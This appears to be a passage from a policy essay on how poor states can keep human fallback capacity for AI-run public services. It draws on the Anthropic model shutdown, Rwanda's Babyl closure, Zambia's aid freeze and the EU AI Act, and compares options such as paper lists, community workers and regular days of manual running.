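Foreign governments should probably worry more about a shutdown like the one in June. On a Friday night, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from supplying them to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the restrictions about 18 days later, on 30 June, as CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports. Older Claude models kept working throughout. A ministry abroad that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had no warning and no standing in the dispute, but it could have switched to an older model the same weekend if its engineers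 had taken the inexpensive precaution of keeping the service compatible with one.

Rwanda permanently lost a supplier, Babyl, which used chatbots to assess patients' symptoms over the phone and then connected them to nurses and doctors. Babyl had a ten-year agreement with the government and reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities, according to *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026). By July 2023 it had 2.5 million registered users and gave up to 4,000 consultations a day, according to *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*. Then its British parent company, Babylon, ran out of money, and Babyl closed within weeks.

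*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* says that the service halted "for system redesign", which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, which attribute the closure to the parent company's finances. Some of the researchers work for Rwanda's social security board, so the phrase may be the official one. The researchers did their interviews months before the closure, so the complaints they collected, such as poor integration with health centres, can't show why the service closed.

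Babyl appears to have provided good care. *Babyl Paradox* (Vota, 2025) summarises research in which actors presented the same symptoms by phone and in person. The phone clinicians asked 60 to 100 percent more questions, ordered 70 percent fewer unnecessary laboratory tests, and were less likely to give in to a request for antibiotics. A ministry cannot judge from such evidence whether the company behind a service will survive.

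*UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (The EastAfrican, 2023) reports that as the company failed, the health minister met Babyl's managers to make a contingency plan, and the ministry advised people to go to the nearest health facility. Spread evenly across about 500 facilities, 4,000 consultations a day would add eight patients to each. That is a burden, but a health centre could probably handle it. A country that had used Babyl instead of building health centres would have had nowhere to send patients.

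### Cheap options for a thin state

Few poor states will keep 107 officials in reserve, so the practical question is how much of their work something cheaper could do.

| Option | In an outage | Against silent errors | In an alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated paper lists | Clerks can repeat payments | None, since the list contains the errors | Useful if one list predates the fault |
| Cash | Works when phones don't | None | Little, unless the ministry has also cut off electronic payments |
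| Community workers | Can take claims and pick out urgent ones | Often know who was wrongly refused | The same, and the model's training doesn't affect them |
| Offline rule-based tool | Makes manual decisions much faster | A crude second opinion | A crude second opinion that the model can't influence |
| Second supplier | Good, if it shares no data centre, network or export regime | Catches some | Catches some, if the ministry rewards it for something else |
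| Neighbouring states | Engineers and copies of data | Outside auditors | Outside auditors, and staff for rechecking |
| Days of manual running | Keep staff in practice | Reveal some | Reveal a change in behaviour, if staff decide before seeing the AI's answer |

Paper lists and cash are the cheapest and most limited fallback. They work well in an outage but are nearly useless in the other two kinds of failure. A government that has only these, or only backups, may believe it has a fallback when it is ready for just one of the three.

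Community workers could handle the urgent cases. If a country has 3,000 village workers, the 45,000 cases a month come to 15 each, or about five hours' work. These workers also know whose crops have failed and who has been widowed. They might favour relatives or charge for a signature, so the ministry would want two people to sign each claim and an auditor to check a few claims in person.

An offline rule-based tool can be a printed card or a simple phone program with a few questions, such as whether the village is on the list of hard-hit places and how much land the family farms. If it cuts the time for an urgent case from 20 minutes to five, the ministry needs 27 officials instead of 107, so its 60 are enough. The tool will make more mistakes than a good AI does on an ordinary day, but anyone can read its rules, and they don't change unless somebody changes them. The rules can still be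 bad, as Robodebt's formula was, even though it was simple enough to fit on a card.

A second supplier, which seems to be the option governments think of first, deserves some scepticism. It helps in an outage if the contract, data connections and security approval are already in place. Judging by the Pentagon's seven months, arranging these seems to be most of the work. One decision in Washington could also make two American suppliers unavailable. A second model helps only partly against the other two kinds of failure, because different companies' models share many errors. It could still reduce the work of rechecking. If it flagged a fifth of the 1.8 million decisions as doubtful, officials would have to check those 360,000, which would take about 430 staff-months, plus a random sample of the rest to see what it had missed.

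Other states can hold copies of data, as Luxembourg does for Estonia, and neighbours can lend engineers. Neighbours' officials would be less useful for deciding claims, since they don't know the country's rules and may not speak its languages. A drought that affects both countries may also keep them busy at home. If both countries rent the same model, they are likely to need help in the same week.

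Regular days of manual running probably bring the most benefit for the effort. If the 60 officials spend one seven-hour day a month, or 5 percent of their time, deciding randomly chosen cases without seeing the AI's answers, they will decide 1,260 cases each month. This keeps them in practice and gives the ministry a monthly comparison between officials and the AI, which would make a sudden change easy to notice. Manual days can't replace field visits, because the officials and the AI may be relying on the same wrong satellite image.

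### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but its duties for high-risk systems, which include those public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, do not yet apply. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

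When these duties apply, people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The public body using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short. In the example above, the fault went unseen for six months, so an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have begun deleting the evidence in the month it discovered the problem. Had the fault lasted four and a half years, as Robodebt did, nearly all of the evidence would have been gone.

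The Act therefore covers the switch quite well, the records partly, and the trained people hardly at all. Overseeing a system is a different job from doing its work. Under the Act, developers can make a system robust with backups or fail-safe plans, but this concerns the technology, and the Act does not require a ministry to be able to run its service by hand. According to Data Protection Report, the duty to improve staff's AI literacy survived the amendment, but that duty does not require that anyone be able to decide a claim without AI.

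Other laws give people a right to a human decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by machine when they have legal or similarly serious effects, although a country can authorise them by law with suitable safeguards. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 lets people ask for a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing.

These are rights for individuals, and a ministry can honour them with very little capacity. If 1 percent of the people in the example asked for a human decision each month, seven officials could handle the resulting 3,000 cases. The ministry would fully comply with the law but could not run the service for even a day without the AI.

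A poor state outside Europe isn't bound by the AI Act but may benefit from it. By the end of 2027, suppliers who want European customers will have to build in ways to stop the system and keep logs, and a ministry elsewhere can ask for the same product.

### Does a reserve cost lives?

The best objection to this is that the people in the reserve are badly needed elsewhere. A nurse who is waiting for an AI system to fail is not treating patients. In a country with only a fraction of the nurses it needs, patients will die every year as a result, whether or not the AI ever fails.

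I think this is right as an objection to full-time reserves of clinicians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping 60 nurses in reserve leads to 40 deaths a year, and that without a reserve a serious AI failure would cause 300 deaths about once every ten years. Such failures would cause 30 deaths a year on average, so even a reserve that prevented all those deaths would do more harm than good.

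The reserve doesn't have to be full-time, though. If the same nurses treat patients as usual and practise one day a month, the lost ward time leads to two deaths a year. Taking them off their wards for three months once a decade adds about one more a year on average. If they then prevent only half of the 300 deaths, they save an average of 15 lives a year. The result depends on the made-up figures, but practice causes so few deaths that the reserve would still save lives overall under most reasonable changes to them.

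For benefits, the reserve would consist of clerks, whom a country can train in weeks. The 47 extra officials would cost $141,000 a year at the earlier wage, or about four cents a decision. The objection still applies, since that money could pay for nurses instead, but it applies to every other item in the budget too, including the AI contract.

Zambia suddenly lost an outside provider of public services in January 2025, when the United States froze its foreign aid and American-funded health workers had to stop work. The government told its own health workers to take on HIV patients as well as they could, but this did not make up for the lost staff, according to *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia*. The courier system for blood samples also collapsed, because American money had paid for four-fifths of it. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV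 response* cites modelling that put the deaths from the disruption of American HIV programmes at more than 120,000 by November 2025, including more than 13,000 children.

Those deaths are model estimates, and they reflect missing drugs and closed clinics as well as missing staff, so they don't show how many lives a reserve of health workers would have saved. They are still some evidence against the idea that a government can improvise such a reserve. Zambia told its existing health workers to step in, but they already had patients of their own.

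A medical advice line in a district without clinicians is the hardest case. Nearly every call is urgent, default rules hardly help, and nobody is available to work one day a month as backup. A printed card in each village with instructions on when to take a feverish child to hospital would be a poor substitute for the AI, but it would work during an outage, and a mother could use it to question advice that seemed wrong. Beyond that, the government would have to accept that the line might one day be down for weeks, and it should at least keep the bus to the hospital running.
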